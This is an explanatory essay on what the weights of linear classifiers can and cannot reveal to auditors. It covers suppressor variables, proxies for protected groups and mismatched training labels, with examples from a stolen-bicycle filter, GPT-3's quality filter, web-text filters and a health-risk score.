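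$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor has a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With c = −0.8, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.39, its weight is about twice that of the informative feature.

Most of the tools also attribute importance to the suppressor. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it, returns roughly the classifier's own weights. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, gives the suppressor a share in both versions that Wilming and colleagues analysed. The nearest case with the opposite decision, which Yadav and colleagues use to recover weights, differs from the original case in both the suppressor and the informative feature.

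Permutation importance measures how much worse a classifier performs after someone shuffles the values of one feature among the cases. In the card example, shuffling "card" would make a quarter of the decisions wrong, because its values would no longer show which messages contain the app's line. The method would correctly rate "card" as important to the filter's accuracy.

The covariance pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero. So do a few other methods, such as one that measures how much the average score changes with a feature's value. All of these methods use the correlations in the data. Wilming and colleagues conclude that nobody can understand even the simplest model with several features without knowing essential properties of its training data.

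Budding and others in the same group measured the effect in an earlier benchmark. They trained logistic regression on 100 synthetic datasets of small images and scored each explanation method on how well it ranked pixels related to the class above unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for the classifier to be almost always right. The covariance pattern came close to 1. The datasets were designed to contain suppressors, and Wilming and colleagues say the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

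*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the remedy to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the case being explained, as LIME does. It then computes the covariance between each feature and that linear model's output, counting training cases near the explained case more heavily. In a test with two informative features and a suppressor, LIME and two similar methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

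PatternLocal also beat the other explanation methods on most image benchmarks, but in one scenario with shapes in varying positions and correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. PatternLocal needs representative training data near every case it explains, so a reviewer would have to obtain more data than they would need to compute a single overall pattern.

### How often suppressors matter

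Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues' examples have unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain and added artificial signals of varying strength to between 2 and 38 of them. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without an added signal got high weights only when the added signals were weak, and these electrodes rarely ranked among the top ten. Simple tests of one electrode at a time also produced false positives, but did so when the added signals were strong.

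These results suggest that a word with one of the largest weights is often related to the target. They are weaker evidence about any particular classifier, because Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is "not straightforward" to know which of their scenarios a real problem resembles. Their experiment also had no strong added disturbance like the one in the simulations by Haufe and colleagues. A reviewer who has a sample of messages can check by computing the covariances.

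### Equally accurate filters with different weights

Even without suppressors, the weights of one classifier are weak evidence about the world, because many different classifiers may fit the same data about equally well (model multiplicity). Suppose one filter relies on "cash" and another on "urgent", and each classifies 90 of 100 test messages correctly. If they make their ten mistakes on different messages, they disagree about 20 of the 100. The first filter may give "urgent" no weight even if thieves use the word.

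Although logistic regression has a single best set of weights, other sets may be almost as good. A new sample or a slightly different penalty can make one of them the best. Haufe and colleagues report that recordings from the same person in the same session often produce considerably different weights, while the covariance patterns stay relatively stable.

When several filters are equally accurate, an operator can submit the one whose list of word weights will look best to a reviewer. Researchers have also found that a developer can sometimes make weights look harmless without changing the predictions on ordinary cases.

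### What defenders of readable weights can answer

Keeping the model sparse leaves a reader only a few weights to consider, but the classifier may still need a suppressor to be accurate. In the card example, a penalty strong enough to remove "card" would leave the filter with only the count of "cash". Half of all messages contain "cash" exactly once, and in half of those it comes from the app, so the filter would get a quarter of all messages wrong. Haufe and colleagues add that a sparse model can use a few features to extract a signal that is present in many, so the features left out may be just as closely related to the target.

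Standardising the features corrects for units and frequency but does not change the correlations between them. In an example from Wilming and colleagues, the suppressor's weight is twice that of the informative feature before standardising and a little over half of it afterwards. The informative feature then correctly ranks higher, but the suppressor still looks like a substantial sign of the class.

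An operator can also constrain the signs, for instance by allowing only positive weights on words that experts associate with theft. This rules out pairs such as 5 and −4. In the card example, a ban on negative weights would set the weight of "card" to zero and reduce accuracy as much as sparsity does. The ban also wouldn't remove every suppressor. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor with twice the weight has a positive sign.

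The best defence of the weights is that they explain the model, and critics blame them for failing to explain the data. In their benchmark study, Wilming and colleagues likewise distinguish features that influence a model's decisions from features that are statistically related to the target. They think a feature should count as important only if it is related to the target, and suggest keeping the features that also influence the model's decisions.

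For an audit, that would discard useful information. "Card" has no relation to asking for cash, but a seller who asks for cash and adds the word "card" lowers his score from 1 to 0 and gets past the filter. The weight of −1 reveals this and the covariance of 0 does not. A reviewer who has both can compare them:

| Weight | Covariance with the score | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
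| not zero | not zero | The feature changes the score, and cases with high scores tend to differ in it |
| not zero | zero | The feature changes the score but may be a suppressor |
| zero | not zero | The feature has no direct effect, but others correlated with it do |
| zero | zero | The feature has no direct effect and no linear relation to the score |

The third row also applies to properties that are not features, such as a seller's age or origin. A reviewer can find these properties only if the sample records them, because they don't appear in the list of weights.

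## How a classifier can track a group that no feature names

Suppose the classified-ads site has users from two groups, A and B, that differ in origin. The bicycle filter has no feature for origin, so origin has no direct effect on any message's score. The filter can still flag one group much more often than the other if the two groups tend to use different words.

A proxy for a group is a feature, or a combination of features, that correlates with membership and can stand in for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a CV and a person's browsing history as examples of proxies for gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a single such feature a simple proxy and a combination a complex proxy. A reader of the bicycle filter's weights might well suspect "Eastside" if many members of group A live there, but complex proxies are much harder to spot.

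### Why deleting the group variable doesn't remove the group

Suppose the filter had a feature for group A, with a weight of 0.6, and every member of A signed off with exactly one of the words "regards" and "cheers", which nobody in B wrote. If the operator deletes the group feature and adds 0.6 to the weight of each word, every message keeps the same score. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, state the general principle that if the group can be computed from the other features, any rule that uses the group has an equivalent that does not use it. They consider the equivalent rule no less legally suspect than the original. They also think perfect redundancy is unlikely but partial redundancy is common.

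If the labels differ between the groups, training without the group feature automatically gives words correlated with group membership some of the weight that the group feature would have had.

Even when the group is in the list, its weight can be a poor guide. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, trained a linear classifier on simulated data to decide who is eligible for health insurance. It accepts a person if

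$$9.37 \times \text{income} + 9.75 \times \text{fitness} - 0.34 \times \text{age} \ge 9.4$$

where age is 1 for people of 40 or over and 0 for everyone else. The weight on age is tiny, yet the classifier accepts 24% of the older people and 86% of the younger ones. Most of that difference must come from income and fitness, which have different distributions in the two age groups.

### Splitting the gap in mean scores

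For a linear classifier, a reviewer can work out exactly how much each feature contributes to the difference between two groups' average scores. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the mean score of group A is the intercept plus each weight times the feature's mean in A, and likewise for B. Subtracting one from the other removes the intercept:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_j w_j \left(m_{j,A} - m_{j,B}\right)$$

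Here m is the mean of feature j in the group. If the feature is a word, m is the share of the group's messages that contain it. The formula holds however strongly the features are correlated.

If "Eastside" has a weight of 1.0 and occurs in 40% of group A's messages and 5% of group B's, and the other words are equally common in both, the groups' average scores differ by 1.0 × 0.35 = 0.35. A reader who knows the town could have guessed from the weights that there would be a gap.

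Now suppose that "Eastside" is equally common in both groups, but the filter has 200 other words, each with a weight of 0.05. Each is 3.5 percentage points more common in A's messages than in B's, so it contributes 0.05 × 0.035 = 0.00175. Together the 200 words contribute 0.35, the same as "Eastside" did. On average, a message from A contains seven more of these words than a message from B. None of them would appear in a list of top weights, since the weight of "cash" is 24 times as large.

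Economists have long used a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study pay. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains that the method divides a wage gap into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part those characteristics can't explain, which arises because the same characteristic may affect pay differently in each group. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns in its full title that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions. That problem doesn't affect the score gap, because a linear classifier applies the same weights to everyone, so there is no second set to choose.

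The list of weights doesn't include the group means. To estimate them, the reviewer needs a sample of messages whose senders' groups she knows, and the site doesn't record origin. Suppose she has 200 messages from each group, and each of the 200 words occurs in 8.5% of A's messages and 5% of B's. The standard error of the difference for any one word is about 2.5 points, so an observed difference of 3.5 points is weak evidence. But if the words occur independently of one another within each group, the standard error of their joint contribution is about 0.02, compared with a contribution of 0.35. She could be confident that the words jointly favour one group without being able to say which of them do so.

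*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) considers a linear model that the operator has already adjusted to achieve demographic parity, meaning that the groups receive the same outcomes on average. The method calculates how this adjustment changes each weight and splits the model's bias into a direct part, from the group variable, and an indirect part, from features correlated with it. It works on any trained linear model without retraining.

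### From scores to flags

People on the site care about being flagged, and a gap in mean scores doesn't determine a gap in flag rates. Return to the filter with four words, where "Eastside" occurs in 40% of A's messages and 5% of B's. Assume that in both groups 60% of messages contain "bike", 30% contain "cash" and 20% contain "serial", and that within each group the words occur independently. The gap in mean scores is 0.35 whatever the threshold, but the flag rates are not:

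| Threshold | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0, the filter flags group A eight times as often as group B. At −0.4, where "Eastside" is no longer necessary for a flag, the ratio falls to 1.2.

Flag rates can also differ when the groups' mean scores are equal. Suppose half of each group's messages contain "cash", half contain "Eastside", and none contain any other listed word. Members of A always use the two words together, and members of B never do. Each word contributes the same amount to both groups' mean scores, which are both −0.9, but the filter flags half of A's messages and none of B's.

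This limits a method that Lundberg proposed in 2020, which uses SHAP values to attribute a disparity to individual features. For a linear classifier, a common version of these values gives the terms of the decomposition above. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that comparing the groups feature by feature can't show whether a model's predictions are independent of the group. The groups may differ only in how features combine, as with "cash" and "Eastside", and a feature-by-feature comparison misses this. Differences in individual features can also cancel out in the score. If two words have the same weight and each group always uses a different one, every message gets the same score, although each word's contribution differs between the groups.

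To calculate flag rates, a reviewer needs a description of how features occur together in each group. Ghosh and colleagues calculate the rates from the weights and a Bayesian network, a diagram of which features depend on which, with a probability for each combination. Their program goes through the features one at a time, similar to Barceló and colleagues' method for counting flagged combinations, but it adds up the probabilities of those combinations instead of counting them.

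In one worked example, a classifier uses four features, P, Q, R and S, each equal to 0 or 1, where P is membership of the group. It accepts a case if P + Q + R − S is at least 2. Q is present in 60% of members and 30% of non-members, while R is present in 50% of each group and S in 30% of each. The classifier accepts 65% of members and 11% of non-members.

The group disappears from the weights in this example if the operator removes P from the sum and lowers the threshold to 1. The classifier then accepts 65% of members and 50% of non-members, because Q is more common among members. A calculation that ignored this correlation and gave Q a probability of 40% in both groups would put both rates at 55%. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) found the same effect with an earlier verifier, FairSquare. None of the decision trees it examined used sex as an input. Every conclusive verdict was "fair"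 when the population model treated all characteristics as independent, but several trees proved unfair once the model included correlations.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their program on synthetic data for which they could calculate the true rates. In the tests with five features and one type of linear classifier, the less-favoured group's acceptance rate averaged 0.089 times the other group's. Their program estimated 0.094, while three other verifiers that ignored the relevant correlations estimated at least 0.233. The program also finished all 100 benchmarks drawn from five real datasets, whereas FairSquare solved at most five before running out of time.

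But the computation grows exponentially with the number of features in the network, so a reviewer checking a filter with 44,000 words would have to treat nearly all of them as independent. If she has enough real messages from both groups, running the filter on them and counting the flags is simpler and safer. A population model is more useful if the sample is small or if she wants to know what would happen on a site with different users, though whoever supplies that model can influence the verdict.

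### Searching for proxies among combinations

A group of features can be a much stronger proxy than any of its members. Checking every possible combination one by one is hopeless for a long list, but a linear model makes a more efficient search possible. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, call any part of the weighted sum a component. A component may include each term wholly, partly or not at all, so 70% of one term plus all of another is allowed. It is a proxy if it exceeds chosen limits on two measures:

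$$\text{association} = \frac{\text{Cov}(P, Z)^2}{\text{Var}(P)\,\text{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(\text{score})}$$

P is the component and Z is the group. Association is the squared correlation between them, and influence is how much the component varies relative to the whole score. Requiring both excludes features that reveal the group but hardly affect the score, and features that affect the score but have little to do with the group.

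The measures give striking results for the two filters with a gap of 0.35. This table assumes equally large groups and the word frequencies given earlier, with "Eastside" in 22.5% of both groups' messages in the filter with 200 extra words:

| Component | Association with the group | Influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Eastside", in the four-word filter | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| One of the 200 words | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
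| All 200 words together | 0.49 | 0.06 |

No single one of the 200 words would attract attention, but their sum is a far better indicator of the group than "Eastside" is.

To find such sums, Yeom and colleagues treat each weighted feature as an arrow whose length shows how much it varies. The angle between two arrows shows how strongly they are correlated. A proxy is a sum whose arrow is long and points in almost the same direction as the group's arrow, or almost the opposite one. The algorithm looks for the longest such arrow inside a cone around each of these directions. An exact search may be intractable, so they also provide an approximate version that overestimates influence. This version can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing above the limits, the model has no proxy. Both versions need the correlations between the features and the group, and both took less than a second on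 the datasets they tried.

Their first dataset came from the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as perpetrator or victim. The scores were based on eight variables, including age, earlier arrests for violent offences and gang membership. The model was not available, so Yeom and colleagues trained a linear regression to imitate it, and this regression explained about 80% of the variance in the scores. Using the records of 290,085 people, they found only weak proxies for race in the regression. Components with an association of at least 0.02 with race reached an influence of 0.23. When the minimum association was raised to 0.04, the influence reached only 0.04, and at 0.07 it was zero. Proxies for gender were weaker still. The original model could still contain stronger proxies, because the regression left about 20%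 of the variance unexplained.

The other dataset covered 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the variables that directly measured race and trained a model to predict rates of violent crime from the 90 remaining variables that had complete data. As the group variable, they used the difference between a community's percentages of black and white residents. The association with this variable was 0.48 for the crime rate and 0.65 for the model's predictions. The strongest association for any single input was 0.73, but a component built from 58 inputs had an association above 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

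Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because other inputs cancelled most of it. A search of this kind can therefore flag a component that has little net effect on the output. The blood marker classifier from the section on suppressors is an example, since it needs a weight on sex to treat men and women alike. If half the patients are women and half of each sex is ill, the sex term has an association of 1 with sex and an influence of 4, yet men and women have equal average scores.

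Yeom and colleagues want their definition to be stricter than equal averages. They describe a discriminatory policing model that someone adjusts by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The model still contains the proxy, and members whose scores didn't change are treated as badly as before. This is a good reason to search for proxy components as well as compare averages, but a reviewer who finds one should check how removing it changes the gap between the averages.

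The limits are a matter of judgement. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either limit much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, practitioners like to grade proxies as low, medium or high, but it isn't clear how to set cut-offs that suit different demographic groups. The paper's framework identifies strong simple proxies and then adjusts the inputs to weaken them.

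### Predicting the group from the features

A reviewer who can't see the weights can still test whether the features contain enough information about the group for a classifier to discriminate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, based such a test on the 80% rule, a rule of thumb used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, a selection process has disparate impact if the protected group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other group's.

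The test starts from the fact that unequal selection reveals group membership. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the protected group and 50% of the others, which is exactly at the limit. Someone who guesses that everyone selected belongs to the other group, and everyone rejected to the protected group, is wrong about 40% of the protected group and 50% of the others. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 45%, where guessing at random gives 50%. In general, if β is the share of the protected group that is selected, the error at the limit is

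$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

The reviewer trains a classifier to predict the group from the remaining features. If even the best possible predictor has an error above a threshold set by the selection rate, no decision rule based on those features can have disparate impact at that rate. Friedler writes in *Interpreting and Auditing Machine-Learning Algorithms* that information about the group can't influence the outcome if nobody can predict the group from the features.

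In the bicycle example, guessing the group from "Eastside" alone would give a balanced error rate of 32.5%. Guessing from how many of the 200 minor words a message contained would lower it to about 16%.

The guarantee depends on the best possible predictor, which the reviewer doesn't have. A weak one may miss a pattern that the operator's classifier uses. Feldman and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms make subtle discrimination easier but also make the test more sensitive. The test also becomes nearly useless when β is small. If an employer selects 1% of the protected group, the predictor's error has to exceed 49.9% for the employer to pass. A company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the protected group and hiring few, which lowers β. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) removes the dependence on β by weighting the two kinds of error unequally,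 and reports perfect agreement with the 80% rule in an experiment.

A failed test shows only that some classifier could discriminate using these features. With the weights, a reviewer can check whether this one does by measuring how well its score or decisions predict the group. She also has to decide which outcome counts as being selected. At a threshold of 0, the bicycle filter passes 90.4% of A's messages and 98.8% of B's. If passing counts as being selected, the ratio of 0.91 satisfies the 80% rule, even though the filter flags A's messages eight times as often as B's.

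### What happens when the operator removes suspicious words

An operator who learns of a proxy may delete the words that reveal the group. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Bias in Bios* with classifiers that predict people's occupations from online biographies. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations and trained several types of classifier, including logistic regression on a bag of words. They then retrained the classifiers without each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs".

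With those words present, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. Across occupations, the classifier tended to do better on women relative to men where women made up a larger share of the occupation, with a correlation of 0.85. After the deletions, the gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but some gaps were still very large and the correlation was 0.74.

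To see how much information about gender was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict it from the cleaned biographies. They balanced the data so that occupation couldn't help predict gender. The model was right 65.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its balanced error rate of 34.5% fails Feldman and colleagues' test at every selection rate, because the minimum error rate it requires is never below 37.5%.

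The deletions were modest. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a neural network trained to predict gender from the cleaned texts gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", all of which the operator could also have deleted. The experiment doesn't show how much deleting more words would have helped. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

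*What's in a Name?* (2019) used the same biographies to test a method for reducing bias. The method helped less on the version without names and pronouns, and the paper's explanation is that removing them had probably already removed most of the information about race and gender. The two accounts are compatible, because an accuracy of 65.5% is too low to reliably guess any one person's gender, but signals this weak can still affect averages over thousands of people.

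### Using a proxy to close a gap

Attempts to make a classifier fairer can also introduce proxies. Some methods use group membership during training to equalise outcomes but don't give the finished classifier access to it. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data to show what can go wrong. In their data, employers had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers hired men far more often. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

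One of these methods nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. In the decomposition, experience lowered women's average score and hair length raised it. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, while some long-haired men with less experience were hired. A reviewer who checked only the group averages would have found little wrong with this classifier, but the weight on hair length would have been obvious in the list of weights.

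Lipton and colleagues found the same effect as in the artificial hair-length example when they used data from about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme and added bias against women to the training labels. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics resembled the men's.

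Lipton and colleagues prefer to use group membership openly and set a separate threshold for each group. They prove that this gives the best accuracy for a given degree of equality, and it never ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one in the same group. The rule is also easier to inspect, because the adjustment appears as two thresholds instead of being spread over the weights. But it treats people differently because of their group, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is legal is debated. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues more broadly, drawing on their work, that minimising a measured disparity while ignoring its causes risks worsening the injustice it was meant to reduce.

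### When is a correlated feature legitimate?

Almost any useful feature is correlated with some group, so a reviewer can't object to every feature that is. American law lets an employer use a criterion with unequal effects if the business needs it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with competence in the job.

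Yeom and colleagues turn this defence into a calculation. The overseer declares one variable exempt, perhaps because it has a direct causal connection to the outcome. A proxy is then excused if the part that remains without that variable is not itself a proxy, and if the whole proxy isn't much more closely associated with the group than the exempt variable is. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago data, the strongest remaining association with race was below 0.033. They attributed much of the proxy use to gang membership, which they consider a plausible cause of involvement in violence. The calculation doesn't establish whether gang membership deserves the exemption.

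Those who would remove more features argue that predicting the label is not enough to justify keeping a feature, since it may do so only because the label reflects past discrimination. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that a classifier may compound an existing injustice even when the labels are correct. In their simulation, the candidates correctly identified in each round of selection became the pool for the next, and the under-represented gender's share kept falling. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may expect practitioners to look for strong proxies and remove them.

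The two sides agree on dropping a feature that is correlated with the group and adds nothing to accuracy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that an employer loses nothing by dropping such variables. It says the employer's best reply is that a candidate may have an unusual attribute that is associated with sex but also contributes to profit, and the model would lose that information. Dropping variables to weaken the proxies for sex may also leave a model with stronger proxies for race, so the article suggests choosing the model whose proxies are weakest on average across the protected groups.

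This common ground is smaller than it looks, because checking features one at a time works badly for complex proxies. The 200 words together may add a good deal to the bicycle filter's accuracy even if each adds almost nothing. An overseer can ask the operator to justify "Eastside", and the operator might answer with theft statistics for the district, but they couldn't discuss 200 words with a weight of 0.05 each in the same way. Yeom and colleagues' exemption covers only one variable, and in the data on American communities, exempting any single variable made no significant difference.

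## What the weights leave out about the training labels

The weights contain no information about who assigned the training labels or why, so a reviewer who has the weights and a large sample of messages may still not know what the classifier learned to predict.

Suppose the bicycle filter has only one feature, "Eastside". In the training data, 10% of the messages with the word have the label 1, against 4% of the others. Logistic regression without a penalty then gives the word a weight of

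$$\ln\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.04/0.96} \approx 1.0$$

On one site, the police have checked every advertised bicycle, and the labels correctly show that 10% of messages that mention Eastside are about stolen bicycles, compared with 4% of other messages. On another site, 20% of the bicycles are stolen whether or not the message mentions Eastside. Moderators there check half of the messages that mention Eastside and a fifth of the rest. They remove every stolen bicycle they find, and the operator labels all other messages as honest. This also produces rates of 10% and 4%, so both filters end up with the same weight, intercept and decisions, even though the second site's weight reflects only where moderators looked.

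Testing the filter against more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, because the filter would do equally well on both sites. The reviewer would need to know which messages the moderators had checked, or have someone check a random sample.

If a benefits agency trains a score on past investigations, and its investigators mostly visited one kind of household, the score will partly predict whom they visited, even if the agency describes it as detecting fraud. Outsiders need the training data to check for this, and the French family-benefits agency withheld that data when it published the code of its score.

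### The quality filter for GPT-3

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, provides a well-documented case of a label that differs from its target. Much of its training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and OpenAI used a logistic regression to select high-quality pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. The filter's features are n-grams (words and short sequences of words), and it uses feature hashing.

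A text was labeled "high quality" if it came from one of a few trusted collections; nobody had rated the pages themselves. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) lists the collections as WebText, Wikipedia and a corpus of web books. WebText consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The other label went to random pages from Common Crawl, regardless of quality. Gururangan and colleagues used public substitutes for WebText and the books, and took 80 million words from each of the three collections and 240 million from Common Crawl. Their classifier was 91.7% accurate on new text from the same sources.

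To find out whose writing such a filter prefers, they scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They could link each school to census data about its surroundings. A school's average score had a correlation of 0.27 with local home values, 0.30 with the share of adults who have a degree, and −0.30 with the share of the county's population that is rural. A regression on 968 of the schools then estimated each association with the others held constant:

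| Difference between two schools | Difference in average quality score |
|---|---|
| Urban share of the county's population 14 points higher | about +1 point |
| Share of adults with a degree 17 points higher | about +1 point |
| Median home value twice as high | about +1 point |
| Four times as many students | about +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each association is small, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in a wholly urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 11 points higher than an otherwise similar school in an area that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. However, the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample is limited to schools that used a particular website template.

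Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of quality. They found no significant difference between the scores of 9,900 articles from factually reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and also lower than fan fiction. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores depended far more on the essay topic, and essays about advertising scored much higher than all the others. They conclude that any choice of reference texts implies a view about whose language is good, so no collection is a neutral standard.

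### What a reader of that filter's weights would have seen

A reviewer who runs phrases through the hashing formula might discover some of the features that raise or lower the filter's scores. In 10,000 opinion pieces from the school newspapers, pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces with first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower than pieces without them. The reviewer could probably have seen signs of this in the weights of "president", "election", "I" and "you".

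The associations with wealth, education and urban location are not in the weights. To find them, a reviewer needs articles from known places. With the weights as well, the reviewer could use the score-gap decomposition to see which phrases put rural schools at a disadvantage.

A reviewer could verify part of the result about factual reliability from the feature code alone, because the code shows that the filter has no way to check a fact. But unreliable outlets might still write differently enough to get lower scores, and a reviewer could rule that out only by scoring their articles.

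The reviewer could not have learned from the weights what "high quality" meant in training. She learned it from OpenAI's description, and without that she might have assumed that editors had rated the pages.

### Later text filters

Developers still use linear filters to select training text, largely because they take little compute. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with a language-model classifier would take about 6,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Its developers instead chose fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists over the document and applies a linear classifier to the average. Since both steps are linear, each word again has a single weight.

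A widely used fastText filter comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for methods of selecting training data. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the filter's examples of high-quality text are synthetic instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and top-rated answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its examples of low-quality text are random web pages. In effect, the label records whether a text looks like an answer to a question.

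The results fit that description. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter trained on the same kinds of text put a news article at the bottom of its ranking, possibly because the article wasn't in question-and-answer form. The GPT-3 filter gave news some of its highest scores. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment that hid benchmark questions and their answers in a large web corpus. The DCLM filter ranked them higher and more consistently than three other filters. Keeping only its top 5% of documents would make any leaked benchmark questions about 20 times as common in the training text. This complicates the case for the filter, because developers judge such filters by the benchmark scores of models trained on the text they select.

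Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, question whether these filters select text that resembles the high-quality examples at all. If a classifier separates a reference collection from ordinary web text as well as possible, a document's score is

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{web}}}$$

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of such a document in the two sources. Suppose recipes make up 10% of both the reference collection and the web, while physics problems make up 1% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.5 and physics problems 0.91, although the collection contains ten times as many recipes. A high score therefore means that a text is unlike the rest of the web as well as like the collection.

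Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models on increasingly narrow selections made by such filters. The models generally got better at answering school science questions. But for two of the reference collections, models trained on narrow selections were worse at predicting the collection's own text than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues think the filters succeed mainly because they remove bad text.

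They also found a filter that gave shorter documents higher quality scores, because the documents in its reference collection were shorter than web pages. In the GPT-3 filter, doubling the length of an opinion piece was associated with a score 9 points higher. Both filters are meant to measure quality, but length affects their scores in opposite directions because their labels came from different collections. The classifiers that Nait Saada and colleagues trained are logistic regressions, but their features are 384 numbers that a neural network computes from each document, so someone reading the weights would not have found a word or unit they could recognise as length.

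Other filters are trained on labels from a language model. FineWeb-Edu, for example, is a small neural network trained to predict the 0-to-5 scores that a large language model gave web pages for educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had another model rewrite 100,000 web texts in the style of Wikipedia and instructed it to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a cut-off of 3, FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters admitted roughly 5% to 7% of rewritten texts that they would have rejected in the original wording.

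The labels are partly at fault. Three people rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the average gap may be smaller for other documents.

### When the label is cost and the target is health

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial tool that produces these scores. It makes its predictions from insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The tool is meant to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but its training label is a patient's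 total medical costs in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the health gap closed, which raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

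The tool looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Any model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce this gap, whether or not it is linear.

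The researchers also trained new predictors that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients ranked highest by the cost predictor accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the illness predictor. A programme that exists to save money might have reason to prefer the cost label, but it should then state saving money as its target.

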